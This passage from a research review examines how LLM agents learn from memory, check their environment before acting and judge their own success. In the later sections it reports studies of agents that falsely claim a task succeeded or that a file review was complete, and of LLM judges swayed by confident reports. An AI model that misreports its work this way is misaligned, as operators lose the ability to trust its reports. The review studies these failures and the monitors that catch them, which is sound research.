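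Like any critic that sees only the trace, the judge adds no new evidence about the environment. The trace may also be incomplete. Because web pages are long, Ouyang and colleagues use the agent's written reasoning in place of its observations, so a lesson can rest on the agent's account of a page rather than on the page itself.

Ouyang and colleagues compared agents with and without this memory on the same benchmarks. On 684 web tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic test websites, memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with one model, and by 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points with two others. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the success rate was 46.5% when the memory held lessons only from successes and 49.7% when it also held lessons from failures. Recording failures evidently helps, provided that they are labeled correctly.

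Mem0 instead extracts important information from conversations over many sessions, according to Dou and colleagues. This might be a customer's address or an earlier complaint. Storing an address doesn't require judging whether a task succeeded, but storing "refund issued" does.

### Designs that change the weights or the harness

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in where developers place an agent's abilities, from the model's weights to its context and then to the harness. Learning can change any of the three. To update the weights, a training program runs the agent many times, scores each run and makes the actions in high-scoring runs more probable. To update the harness, a person or a program edits the prompts, tools or control code and keeps the edits that seem to help. When a program does this, it also uses scores.

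VIGIL and Pera are partly learning designs, since an agent that runs with a new prompt or procedure has learned something. But their changes start from a diagnosis of particular events, while a training program needs only a numerical score for each run and may never identify what went wrong.

The source of that number affects what the agent learns. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a paper on agents that control robots, cites an experiment that compared two sources. Training against a learned model of success raised task success by 10.2 points but also raised the rate of failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's signal of task completion raised success with no significant increase in such failures.

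The table sets the designs side by side.

| Design | What it senses | What does the sensing, and when | Who acts on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springdrift | Harness state, tool errors, logged outcomes | The Curator, at the start of every cycle | The agent, sometimes its operator | One 23-day deployment |
| VIGIL | Logged events, including delays and receipts | A separate program, in batches started by hand | Whoever applies the proposed changes | One case study with 12 events |
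| Pera | Changes inside and outside the agent | Sensors and signal processors, during and between tasks | The control plane, through lifecycle tasks | Argument and worked examples |
| Reflexion | Feedback that an attempt failed | An evaluator, after each attempt | The agent, on its next attempt | Controlled experiments |
| ReasoningBank | Nothing beyond the trace, which a judge labels | An LLM judge, after each task | The agent, on similar later tasks | Controlled experiments |
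| Mem0 | Nothing new; it keeps information from conversations | A model that extracts it from the conversation | The agent, in later sessions | Controlled experiments |
| Weight updates | A score for each run | A test, simulator or judge, after each run | The training program | Controlled experiments |

The designs that sense the most have the weakest evidence behind them, though this doesn't show that they fail. Nobody has yet compared agents that differ only in their sensing, which would settle whether these designs work. Researchers have properly tested the memory and learning designs, and some of these tests examined the judgments of success or failure on which stored lessons depend.

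### How wrong the verdicts can be

If an LLM judge labelled the lamp complaint a success, ReasoningBank would store "issue the refund and confirm it to the customer" as a proven strategy.

Ouyang and colleagues measured how much such mistakes matter. On the shopping tasks, their judge agreed with the true outcome 72.7% of the time. If 40% of runs succeed and the judge is equally likely to mislabel a success or a failure, more than a third of the runs it labels successes are really failures. The researchers then replaced the judge with true labels and flipped a fixed share at random to simulate judges of different accuracy. Results were best with perfect labels but similar for simulated accuracies between 70% and 90%, which suggests that memory can tolerate many wrong labels.

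Real judges make systematic mistakes. A judge with a consistent weakness keeps approving the same kind of mistake, whereas randomly flipped verdicts scatter wrong lessons over unrelated tasks. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) studied agents that grade their own runs and reuse the ones with high grades. They found that wrong runs got inflated grades, and that the runs with the most inflated grades had the most influence on later work.

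They show how this builds up when the system retrieves memories by grade. Let Q be a memory's grade and T a number that sets how much grades matter, and let the chance of retrieving the memory be proportional to

e^(Q/T).

Suppose a store holds 80 correct memories with grade 1 and 20 wrong ones, with T = 0.5. If the wrong memories are correctly graded 0, they make up 3.3% of retrievals. If the agent grades them 0.8 instead, they make up 14.4%. Retrieving by similarity alone doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still sees the high grades and gives those memories more weight.

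A stronger judge did not solve this problem in the memory stores that Asadolahi and colleagues examined. More capable models graded more accurately overall, but their remaining errors still tended to fall on the runs that the agent had overrated. A signal whose errors differed from the agent's, a property called independence here, did help. On BIRD, a benchmark of questions that an agent answers by querying databases, accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% when the team used such a signal to mark down the inflated memories.

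Updating weights seems to require more accurate verdicts than updating memory does. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how noisy checks affect training, cites a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. ReasoningBank tolerated an accuracy of 70%. The gap is suggestive, but the tasks and kinds of error differ, so these figures don't establish general limits.

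Some verdicts are far below any of these levels. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports on an agent that had to build its own success detector for a robot placing objects. The agent calibrated the detector on 16 attempts. The detector then classified 699 later attempts as successes, but 91% of them were failures. A memory built from those attempts would therefore consist mostly of failures labeled as successes.

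### Right verdicts and wrong lessons

An accurate verdict on a task doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn a useful lesson from it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, retested ReasoningBank with a newer model and replaced the LLM judge's verdicts with the benchmark's own. On WebArena, memory raised success by only 1.5 points over an agent without memory, which was within the noise of three runs. The benchmark usually starts with easy tasks. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the agent with memory did 4.5 points worse than the one without.

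Its stored lessons show some of the reasons. In the map tasks, the site sometimes failed to load in time, so the agent estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path over a sphere. Occasionally the estimate matched the expected answer. The "success" verdict was then correct, but the agent stored the lesson that it should estimate distances instead of using the route planner, and it retrieved that lesson more and more often. In other cases, a bug in the benchmark marked a good answer wrong, and the agent invented an explanation for a failure that had not happened.

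Ye and colleagues then gave the lesson-writer the scoring criteria, a record of whether each click or entry had worked, and clearer instructions about what the environment allows. These additions recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. This modestly supports deeper sensing, since part of the added information was feedback from the environment, but the shuffled agents still did worse than an agent with no memory.

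*Hippo* (2026) gives a starker case of an accepted answer reached without a sound method. One task asked for popular code repositories to which a user had contributed, and the correct answer was "N/A". The agent stored a lesson to answer "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. Three related tasks did have repositories to report, but the agent answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each. A later version of the system stored a lesson on how to look up the repositories, and all 24 attempts succeeded. Two parts of the system had changed by then, so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference.

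Chance can also mislead in the other direction, when a good choice fails. Nakayashiki built 256 artificial tasks, each with a choice between a reliable tool and a less reliable one, and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool. In the relevant case, a scripted agent chose the better tool, but it failed by bad luck. A model wrote a lesson from that run using ReasoningBank's instructions, and a fresh session of the same model chose a tool for the next run after seeing the lesson and the full log. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. Six models accounted for most of this. The rate fell to 3.1% when the instructions were the same for successes and failures and let the model conclude that nothing needed to change. The test had only one choice and one lesson, so it can't show how often agents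 in real use make this mistake.

Lessons also change in meaning as a model rewrites them. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent that needed to go back before starting a new search, but the stored rule was to always go back from a results page.

Deleting a wrong lesson from an agent's memory only partly fixes the problem. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) tested agents on shop tasks where they retrieved a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. Agents succeeded in 40% of 60 runs with the lesson in place, 55% with it deleted and 65% with it corrected. The researchers chose these tasks because the lesson was wrong, so the gains are weak evidence about average tasks. *StateWise* (2026) found the same pattern with stored facts. In 150 cases, corrupting a single record impaired the agent's work with everything else unchanged,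 and deleting the record made the agent safer but left it without information it needed. To correct a record, a person or system has to find out what is true as well as suspect an error.

Memory can also affect whether an agent checks the results of its actions. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that relied on outdated experience from an earlier task. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves read back the stored result of their first change in 30% of runs and succeeded in 46%. Agents given a hand-written history of that task, in which the agent reads back what it has saved, did the same in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. With the same history minus the read-back step, agents checked in 17% of runs and succeeded in 58%.

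## Whether agents check the state of their environment before acting

The read-back rates in *Experience Rot* measure how often agents look at available evidence, which is the second link between an error and its repair. Other 2026 studies measure the same link earlier, by counting how often agents check their environment before they act.

Counting how often agents check state before acting requires separating state queries, such as looking up an order, from state-changing actions, such as issuing a refund. Planning theorists call the two "epistemic" and "ontic". In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call the corresponding tools "read-only" and "mutating". In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) divide everything a customer-service agent does into saying, reading and writing.

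### A test with hidden planning models

The most direct measurement comes from *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, an October 2026 study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. They described 50 tasks in plain English and backed each one with a formal model that the agent never sees. The model defines the possible states and actions, the starting state, the goal states, and the state each action leads to where it is applicable. An action is applicable in a state only if the model defines a next state for it. A plan is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the final state is a goal state. A program can check this, so the researchers needed no LLM judge.

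Three of the five domains are standard planning puzzles: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The other two are new, and involve assigning traffic to servers and patients to hospital beds. Forty tasks can be solved in 2 to 63 actions, and the other ten are impossible, for example because the destination city has no truck.

In the offline setting, a model reads the rules and the starting situation, then returns a complete plan or declares the task unsolvable. In the online setting, it works as an agent with nine tools. Seven only return information, such as the goal, the rules for each action or the current state, while one carries out an action and one ends the run. The agent can mix queries and actions, within a budget that allows a state query before every step of the shortest solution. If it misspells an object's name, it gets an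 error message and can continue, but if it tries an action that the current state doesn't allow, the run ends as a failure. The instructions warn the agent that such an action ends the run and advise it to query the state when unsure.

In one server task, each of two servers handles one bucket of traffic and a third bucket is unassigned. The agent must put all three buckets on the first server and switch off the second, which is allowed only when it has no load. If the agent tries to switch off the second server before moving its bucket, the run ends. Querying the state beforehand would have shown that the server had a load of 1. GPT-4o solved this task in eight calls. It read the overview and the rules, queried the state once, took four actions and submitted.

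The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They did 1,200 offline runs across six prompting methods and 600 online runs across three agent designs. The first design was ReAct, in which the model alternates a reasoning step with a tool call. The second was a version of Reflexion that writes a lesson after each malformed call. The third was ReAct with a critic that reviews every proposed action or submission.

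### Why acting need not be harder than planning

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an online agent can always match an offline planner, provided the budget is large enough. Take any offline planner P. Build an agent that first makes four information calls, for the overview, the objects, the action rules and the current state. Together these determine everything that P would have read. The agent then runs P internally, carries out the resulting plan π one action at a time, and submits. It needs

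4 + |π| + 1

calls, where |π| is the number of actions in the plan. In the server task above, that is 9 calls out of a budget of 20.

The environment is deterministic and only the agent changes it, so a plan that is valid offline reaches the same final state online. A plan that fails offline already scores zero, so the agent cannot do worse online. Every successful offline plan in the study fit within the online budget. If an agent scores lower than the same model did offline, the cause must therefore be how its harness presents the task, what the agent chooses to look at, or when it commits to an action.

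### What the agents did

All four models did worse online. The table shows the share of the 40 solvable tasks that each one completed.

| Model | Offline, direct prompt | Offline, best method | Online, best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

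The agents rarely checked the state of their environment before acting. Only 7.3% of their actions followed a state query made since the previous action. An average run had 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries, and in 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never queried the state. Inapplicable actions ended 84% of the failed runs on solvable tasks.

An agent can succeed with a low rate. GPT-4o's successful run on the server task scores 25% because it queried the state only once, before the first of its four actions. The agent in the proof also queries once, so with 5.8 actions it would score about 17%. An ideal agent could work out each new state from the starting state and its own actions. The runs with no queries are more worrying because those agents had nothing they could use to correct their picture of the environment.

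The agents also rarely noticed that a task could not be done. They recognised this in 10 of 120 online runs on unsolvable tasks and in 22 of 240 offline runs. Most of the other online runs ended with an inapplicable action. Across 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, online and offline combined, a model wrongly declared the task impossible only once.

### Why the critic did not help

Neither Reflexion nor the critic beat plain ReAct for any model. On solvable tasks, inapplicable actions ended 67% of ReAct's runs and 66% of runs with the critic. But each rejection by the critic used up a call, and the share of runs that exhausted the call budget rose from 0.6% to 15.0%.

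The critic was the same model reading the same history without tools, so it added no evidence about the environment. The same is true of any critic that sees only the trace. Where the agent had looked up the rules, the critic could in principle have worked out the state from them and the earlier actions, but the agent had just got that calculation wrong.

Checking without new information can work when an agent has the facts it needs but makes a mistake in reasoning from them. *Can We Close the Loop in 2026?* (2026), a blog post on agents that verify their own work, describes a DeepMind experiment in which a model checked each step of its plan against the task's rules and rewrote the plan if a step broke them. Planning success rose from 50% to 89%. The same procedure could not have discovered the missing refund, because a task's rules don't show whether a payment was made.

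A critic that lacks evidence may also accept the agent's unverified claims. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a verifier approved a flight change after the agent claimed that a gift card with a $200 balance would cover a $192 fare difference. The airline's system blocked the payment, reporting that the balance was too low, so no harm followed. The paper suggests giving such a verifier the results of earlier lookups or its own read-only tool.

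### Whether rare checking explains the gap

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues caution against attributing the agents' worse online performance to their not checking the environment, since the offline planners did not check either and still did better. Rare checking explains why the agents gained nothing from the queries available to them, but not why they did worse than planners that had no queries.

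The researchers think overconfident commitment is the likelier cause. An offline planner has to produce a whole plan, whereas an agent commits to one action at a time, before it has a complete plan and based on beliefs about the state that it seldom checks. They did not test this explanation. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) gives it some support. In that study, newer models wrote a plan and then passed it to an ordinary ReAct loop. On three of four benchmarks, depending on the model, only 12% to 45% of runs carried out the declared steps in order, and longer plans generally fared worse. Harnesses that enforced a plan's structure raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 36% to 44% on a set of software repairs. The best of these harnesses on ALFWorld runs several candidate plans and keeps the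 most promising result, so part of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

Another possible cause is that offline planners received the rules for every action in their prompt, while agents had to ask for them. The 7.3% figure counts only queries of the current state, so it doesn't show how often agents didn't ask for the rules. Offline planners, which had no tools, also struggled to keep track of preconditions. Under each offline method, 46% to 64% of plans for solvable tasks contained an inapplicable action.

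The study has other limits. The team chose older models without built-in long reasoning because the methods under test were designed for them. It ran each configuration once, and with 40 solvable tasks, an online difference between designs had to reach 22.5 percentage points to pass its statistical test, so the study could have missed a useful critic. Treating every inapplicable action as fatal is also harsher on agents than many real systems, which would return an error message and allow another try. The test environments change only when the agent acts, so a fresh query is more useful in a live shop, where another process may alter the order.

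### Checking in newer models

Recent models still often act too early. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses. In one part of the test, the agent had to take exactly one action after establishing certain facts. To refund a duplicate charge, for example, it had to find the right charge, verify that it was a duplicate and confirm that it qualified for a refund. A program compared each run with a hidden list of required facts, and a fact about one charge did not count as evidence about another.

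In 37% to 67% of the runs in which agents acted, they did so before completing the required lookups. The figure for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness, Claude Code, was 39%. When agents completed the lookups first, they succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs in nine of the ten configurations, and in 83% in the other. Agents therefore seem to have more trouble completing the lookups than acting on what they find. But they may have completed the lookups mainly on easier cases, so forcing them to look would not necessarily raise the success rate to 93% across all cases.

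The standard is also strict, because an agent that skipped just one lookup counts as acting too early, and these cases required about 6.5 lookups on average. In the planning study, by contrast, most agents that acted had never queried the state.

Acting less readily does not necessarily make an agent fail less often. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of cases in one harness and 29% in the other. But it took no action at all in 1% of cases in the first harness and 37% in the second, so its overall failure rate was nearly the same in both.

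Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 cases and ran them with three of the configurations. The agents acted less often than before, but still did so in 47% to 54% of runs. In 65 of those 66 runs, the agent called the tool that should have supplied the record, although not necessarily before acting. Warning the agents that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. The three agents acted in 21, 20 and 21 of the 43 cases with the warning, and in 23, 20 and 23 without it. Advice to query the state also had little apparent effect in the planning study.

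Skipped checks often go unnoticed because the unchecked assumption happens to be true. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a customer who asks to cancel a flight and says they booked it that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date, and if the customer is right, the final database is correct and the run passes. To find such cases, the researchers turned the written policy into code, identified the facts it required before each state-changing call, and searched the earlier trace for any query that would have supplied them. On the airline tasks of a corrected τ²-bench, between 8% and 17% of runs with state-changing calls, depending on the model, lacked a necessary query and still ended correctly.

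*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies a similar method to individual calls. In a ReAct agent's passing runs, 25.4% of successful state-changing calls in the airline tasks and 47.6% in the shop tasks lacked a required earlier query. Because these runs passed anyway and the benchmark's customers tell the truth, more checking would not have raised the scores, but it would protect the business from a customer who lies.

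How much an agent checks its environment depends heavily on the task. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), agents could scan and take measurements as they moved through an environment. The frontier models did most of this in the first few steps and then turned to moving, although the amount of scanning and measuring differed sharply between models. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave agents files about public services. When the prompt was open-ended, 97% of runs read at least one of the relevant files, but only 17% produced anything. When the prompt explicitly asked for a summary, 86% produced a document but only 50% read the files, so many agents summarised material they had not opened.

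### Training agents to decide when to check

If instructions have little effect, training might do better. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, trained small models to choose at each step between acting at once, reflecting first and fetching outside knowledge. They started from demonstrations in which the correct next action, a, is known. The untrained model predicts an action aᵖ, and if that is wrong, it thinks again and gives a revised action aʳ. This sorts every step into one of three situations:

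- aᵖ = a: the model can act at once.
- aᵖ ≠ a but aʳ = a: the model needs to reflect.
- aᵖ ≠ a and aʳ ≠ a: the model needs knowledge.

The team marked the second and third situations in the training text, with the reflection or relevant knowledge written out. After a first round of training on this text, the model attempted the same steps again, and a second round taught it to prefer the correct outputs to its own wrong ones. The trained model produces the marker itself whenever it needs to reflect or fetch knowledge.

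In one household task, the model was already holding a newspaper and proposed to pick up a second. It then reasoned that it had to put the first one down, and went to the drawer instead. Unmet preconditions of this sort ended most failed runs in the planning study, but here the model caught the problem without a new observation.

On ALFWorld, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 84.3% of tasks while fetching knowledge for 15% of its actions. With the same model, the best competing method that used knowledge at every step reached 77.6%, and the best that used none reached 78.4%. The advantage of using knowledge selectively fits the earlier calculation that a check is worthwhile only when an error is likely enough.

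The training does not quite teach an agent to check its environment. When the agent reflects, it rereads its trace, and the knowledge it fetches consists of general rules drawn from earlier runs, such as finding an object before cleaning it. Neither would reveal that a particular refund is missing. The same training method might work if the agent queried the state of its environment instead of fetching rules, but Qiao and colleagues did not try that, and it would still require demonstrations with known correct actions.

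### Harness rules that force a check

The other option is to take the decision away from the model. According to *Can We Close the Loop in 2026?*, most checking by agents in production works this way. Spotify's coding agent, for instance, has a single "verify" tool that runs builds, tests and formatters and returns pass or fail.

How well a verification rule works depends on where it is enforced. Lim and colleagues tested bank customer-service agents that must verify a customer's identity before changing an account. At first, a program tracked the phase of the conversation and allowed changes only in the right phase. When the program identified the wrong phase, an agent could change an account without verifying the customer. The team then attached the verification requirement to the tools that make the changes. None of the 467 changes that followed was unauthorised, and the agents completed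 about as many tasks as before.

Such a rule is useful only if the tool does not already enforce it. *Reason Less, Verify More* contrasts an airline tool with a shop tool. The airline tool cancels any reservation that exists, so a rule applied before the call can prevent a forbidden cancellation. The shop tool already refuses to cancel an order unless it is pending, so a rule that checks this first is redundant.

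Harnesses can also check a command before it runs. The checker in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) examines a shell command's syntax, whether the program it calls exists, and whether its options are valid. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. The harness in *Schema* (2026) compares the result of each action with a prediction. If they match, the plan continues without another call to the model. If they don't, the harness discards the rest of the plan and returns the unexpected result to the agent. This allows frequent checks with few model calls, but it needs a program that can predict what each action will do. *FIRE* (2026) adds rules that can apply when the agent tries to stop. For example, if the agent has started a web server without making sure that it will keep running, the harness instructs the agent to relaunch the server and test it from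 a later call.

These rules reliably change what agents do, but there is less evidence that they raise the number of completed tasks. In *Soteria* (2026), an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 office and data tasks, typically by not checking the folder before writing a file or not reading the file back afterwards. It broke none when the rules were enforced, but these results only measure whether the agent followed the rules, and an agent can read a file back and still miss the mistake in it. In the planning study, a rule that intercepted inapplicable actions would have turned every fatal error into an error message, but Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues leave open whether the agents would then have recovered.

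## Whether agents can judge their own success

An agent that has read a file back still has to decide whether the file is correct. Before most language models had tools, researchers were already studying this kind of judgement by asking models to review their own answers to maths and logic problems.

### Early work on self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer school maths problems, criticise its answers and answer again, without telling it whether it had been right. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two, so it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This prevents the model from changing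 a right answer, so its accuracy can't fall. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024) tested finding errors separately from fixing them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*. They gave models step-by-step solutions and asked for the first wrong step, if there was one. GPT-4 did best, with about 53% accuracy. When the researchers pointed out the wrong step, a model that rewrote the solution from there often reached the correct answer.

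Training can improve a model's ability to correct its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) rewarded a Gemini model for improving on its first attempt at competition maths problems. Before this training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, whereas afterwards it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, often recheck their steps without being asked.

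But a maths problem contains everything needed to check the answer, and a customer's request for a refund does not.

### False success in customer service

Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of τ²-bench, from eight model families including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. 1,730 of the runs failed the benchmark's check of the final state. A program searched the closing message of each failed run for phrases indicating completion, such as "successfully" or "all set", and phrases indicating failure or an unresolved task, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". Runs with only completion phrases counted as false successes, runs with only failure or unresolved phrases as honest failures, and the rest as ambiguous.

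| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone support | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. False successes totaled 616, or 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs.

A person who read 200 of the labelled runs agreed with the program on 183 of them. That sample left out the ambiguous runs, which are a fifth of all failures. If all of them were false successes, the overall share of false successes would be 56%. The program also didn't check whether the agent's claim was about the part of the task that failed. An agent that refunds the right amount to the wrong card and then writes that the refund "has been processed" would count as a false success, even though its statement is literally true.

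False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, compared with 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a reasoning model. In these runs, the Qwen model mostly reasoned about why its action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a similar habit in DeepSeek v4 Pro, which uses rough calculations in its reasoning to conclude that a task may have succeeded. According to the post, such cases often involve no planned deception, so reading the reasoning is not enough to understand them.

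### Agents that report a status

Labels based on phrases may be unreliable, so Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and shopping. An AppWorld agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and unit tests separately check whether it completed the task. Advani kept only two of the four agent designs because the other two never wrote "fail". The remaining agents reported a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) they reported "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, all from 2024 or earlier, so the figure may not describe current agents.

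In Advani's data, the agents wrote "fail" 454 times and were right every time. They wrote "success" 2,014 times and were wrong in about 71% of those runs. An operator learned little from a "success" status, because 29% of the runs with that status had succeeded, compared with 24% of all runs with a status.

Robots controlled by LLMs have the same problem. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had four models control a simulated household robot and compared each model's closing report with the simulator's record. On a task that required swapping two objects, DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 runs but failed in about a quarter of them. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also overestimated their success. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in all 34 of its runs, so the task could not test whether it would report a failure correctly. Sometimes a model refused to start because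 it treated the task as already finished. The system stored each report as a memory for later runs, and Shaji and colleagues suspect that false reports are one reason memory did not consistently improve success.

### Why LLM judges missed false success

Advani gave five LLM judges 295 of the τ²-bench runs, split roughly evenly between successes, false successes and honest failures, and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, whatever the prompt. Giving them a checklist or telling them to go through the run turn by turn made little difference. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's specification of the task, including the expected actions, and the best of these scored 0.63. Missing information does not explain that judge's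 errors, because it could have compared the expected actions with the actual ones.

The closing message seems to have misled the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the highest score, 0.64, when Advani deleted that message, compared with 0.58 when it could read it. Three of the other four judges also improved without the message, though mostly by little. Three judges rated runs with confident claims 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs with admissions of failure, regardless of the true outcome.

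On AppWorld, the judges saw only the sequence of calls the agent had made. Advani found that they took longer and more complex sequences as a sign of completion, and the best AUROC was 0.54. This is weaker evidence against judges than it looks, because the test contained only failed runs, half of them false successes and half honest failures. A judge that correctly rated every run as incomplete would have given them all the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC was as low as 0.27, which means it tended to rate the false successes as more complete than the honest failures. This fits Advani's explanation, but the test doesn't measure how often a judge would mistake a false success for a real one.

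### What simple text classifiers add

Advani also trained much simpler programs to tell false successes from real ones. The programs count the words and word pairs in a run, give more weight to those that are rare in other runs, and learn from labelled examples which of them go with false success. On τ²-bench, with no task appearing in both the training and test runs, a classifier built from decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.83, and logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or word pair, reached 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than either.

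These classifiers had a large advantage over the judges because they had learned from thousands of labelled runs on the same benchmark. From such examples, a classifier can learn which phrases and tool replies tend to come before a failed check in a particular shop. A judge without those examples may accept a confident report as true.

Some of the advantage may come from how the runs are labeled. By definition, every false success contains a claim of completion, whereas a successful run can end in any words. Advani tested this by training a classifier without the closing message, and its AUROC fell only to 0.924, from 0.932 with the full text. However, those scores are close to what Advani obtained when the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test runs, so the classifier may have partly learned which tasks tend to fail.

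The AppWorld classifier scored 0.95 using only the sequence of calls. Many lookups followed by a report pointed to a false claim of success, while repeated attempts to place an order pointed to an admitted failure. But like the AppWorld judges, this classifier was given only failed runs. It can distinguish agents that admit failure from agents that don't, which the agent's own status field already does. As tested, it can't be used to separate false claims of success from true ones.

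For operators, Advani gives a practical comparison. If each monitor flags the 10% of runs it finds most suspicious, the τ²-bench classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge 13%. The comparison is not fair, because the two monitors worked on different mixtures of runs. The share of false successes in a test set equals

flag rate × precision ÷ recall.

The classifier's precision was 50%, which gives 0.10 × 0.50 ÷ 0.72, or about 7%. The judge's precision was 58%, which gives about 45%. When 45% of runs are false successes, a monitor that flags 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, and the classifier scored 0.83 against the judge's 0.64. The classifier also takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

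In a batch of 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, the classifier would flag 100 runs, 50 of them correctly, and miss 20 false successes. That is accurate enough to help decide which runs a person should read first, as Advani recommends, but not to reopen cases automatically. The classifier also transfers poorly between domains. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on shop runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.71. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, logistic regression recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83, but the decision trees got worse.

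A classifier that reads only the trace can't verify that a particular refund took effect. This is true of any monitor that reads only the trace, including those that need no labelled failures.

### Whether a customer who can check makes agents honest

False successes made up only 3% of failures in telephone support, where the simulated customer can inspect the phone. Advani presents the link between independent verification and fewer false successes as a hypothesis, because τ²-bench has only one domain with such verification, and it produced just 15 false successes.

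The labels probably don't explain the gap. The program's list of phrases fits refunds and bookings better than phone repairs, so it may have missed some claims of success in the telephone runs. But the program labels a message ambiguous if it matches no phrase. Even if all the ambiguous telephone runs were false successes, the share would be 21%, less than half that of the other domains.

Other differences are harder to dismiss. Repairing a phone connection is a different job from changing a booking, and agents failed only half as often in telephone support, so the remaining failures may have been of another kind. A customer who can check the phone can also tell the agent that there is still no signal before it writes its closing message. The agent may then make fewer false claims because it is better informed, not because it is more inclined to honesty. Advani did not separate these explanations,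 which would require running the same telephone tasks with customers who can inspect the phone, customers who can't, and customers who can but never report what they find.

### False reports about the agent's own work

Better information can't prevent every false claim, because some contradict what is already in the agent's trace. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. The files fit within every model's context window, and the tool calls showed which ones the agent had opened. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

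Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within a model family, more capable models were no more likely to disclose the files they had left unread. Requiring agents to delegate to sub-agents made reviews more complete, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading.

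Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers designed the tasks to demand thoroughness after finding that simpler collections did not reliably lead agents to make false claims.

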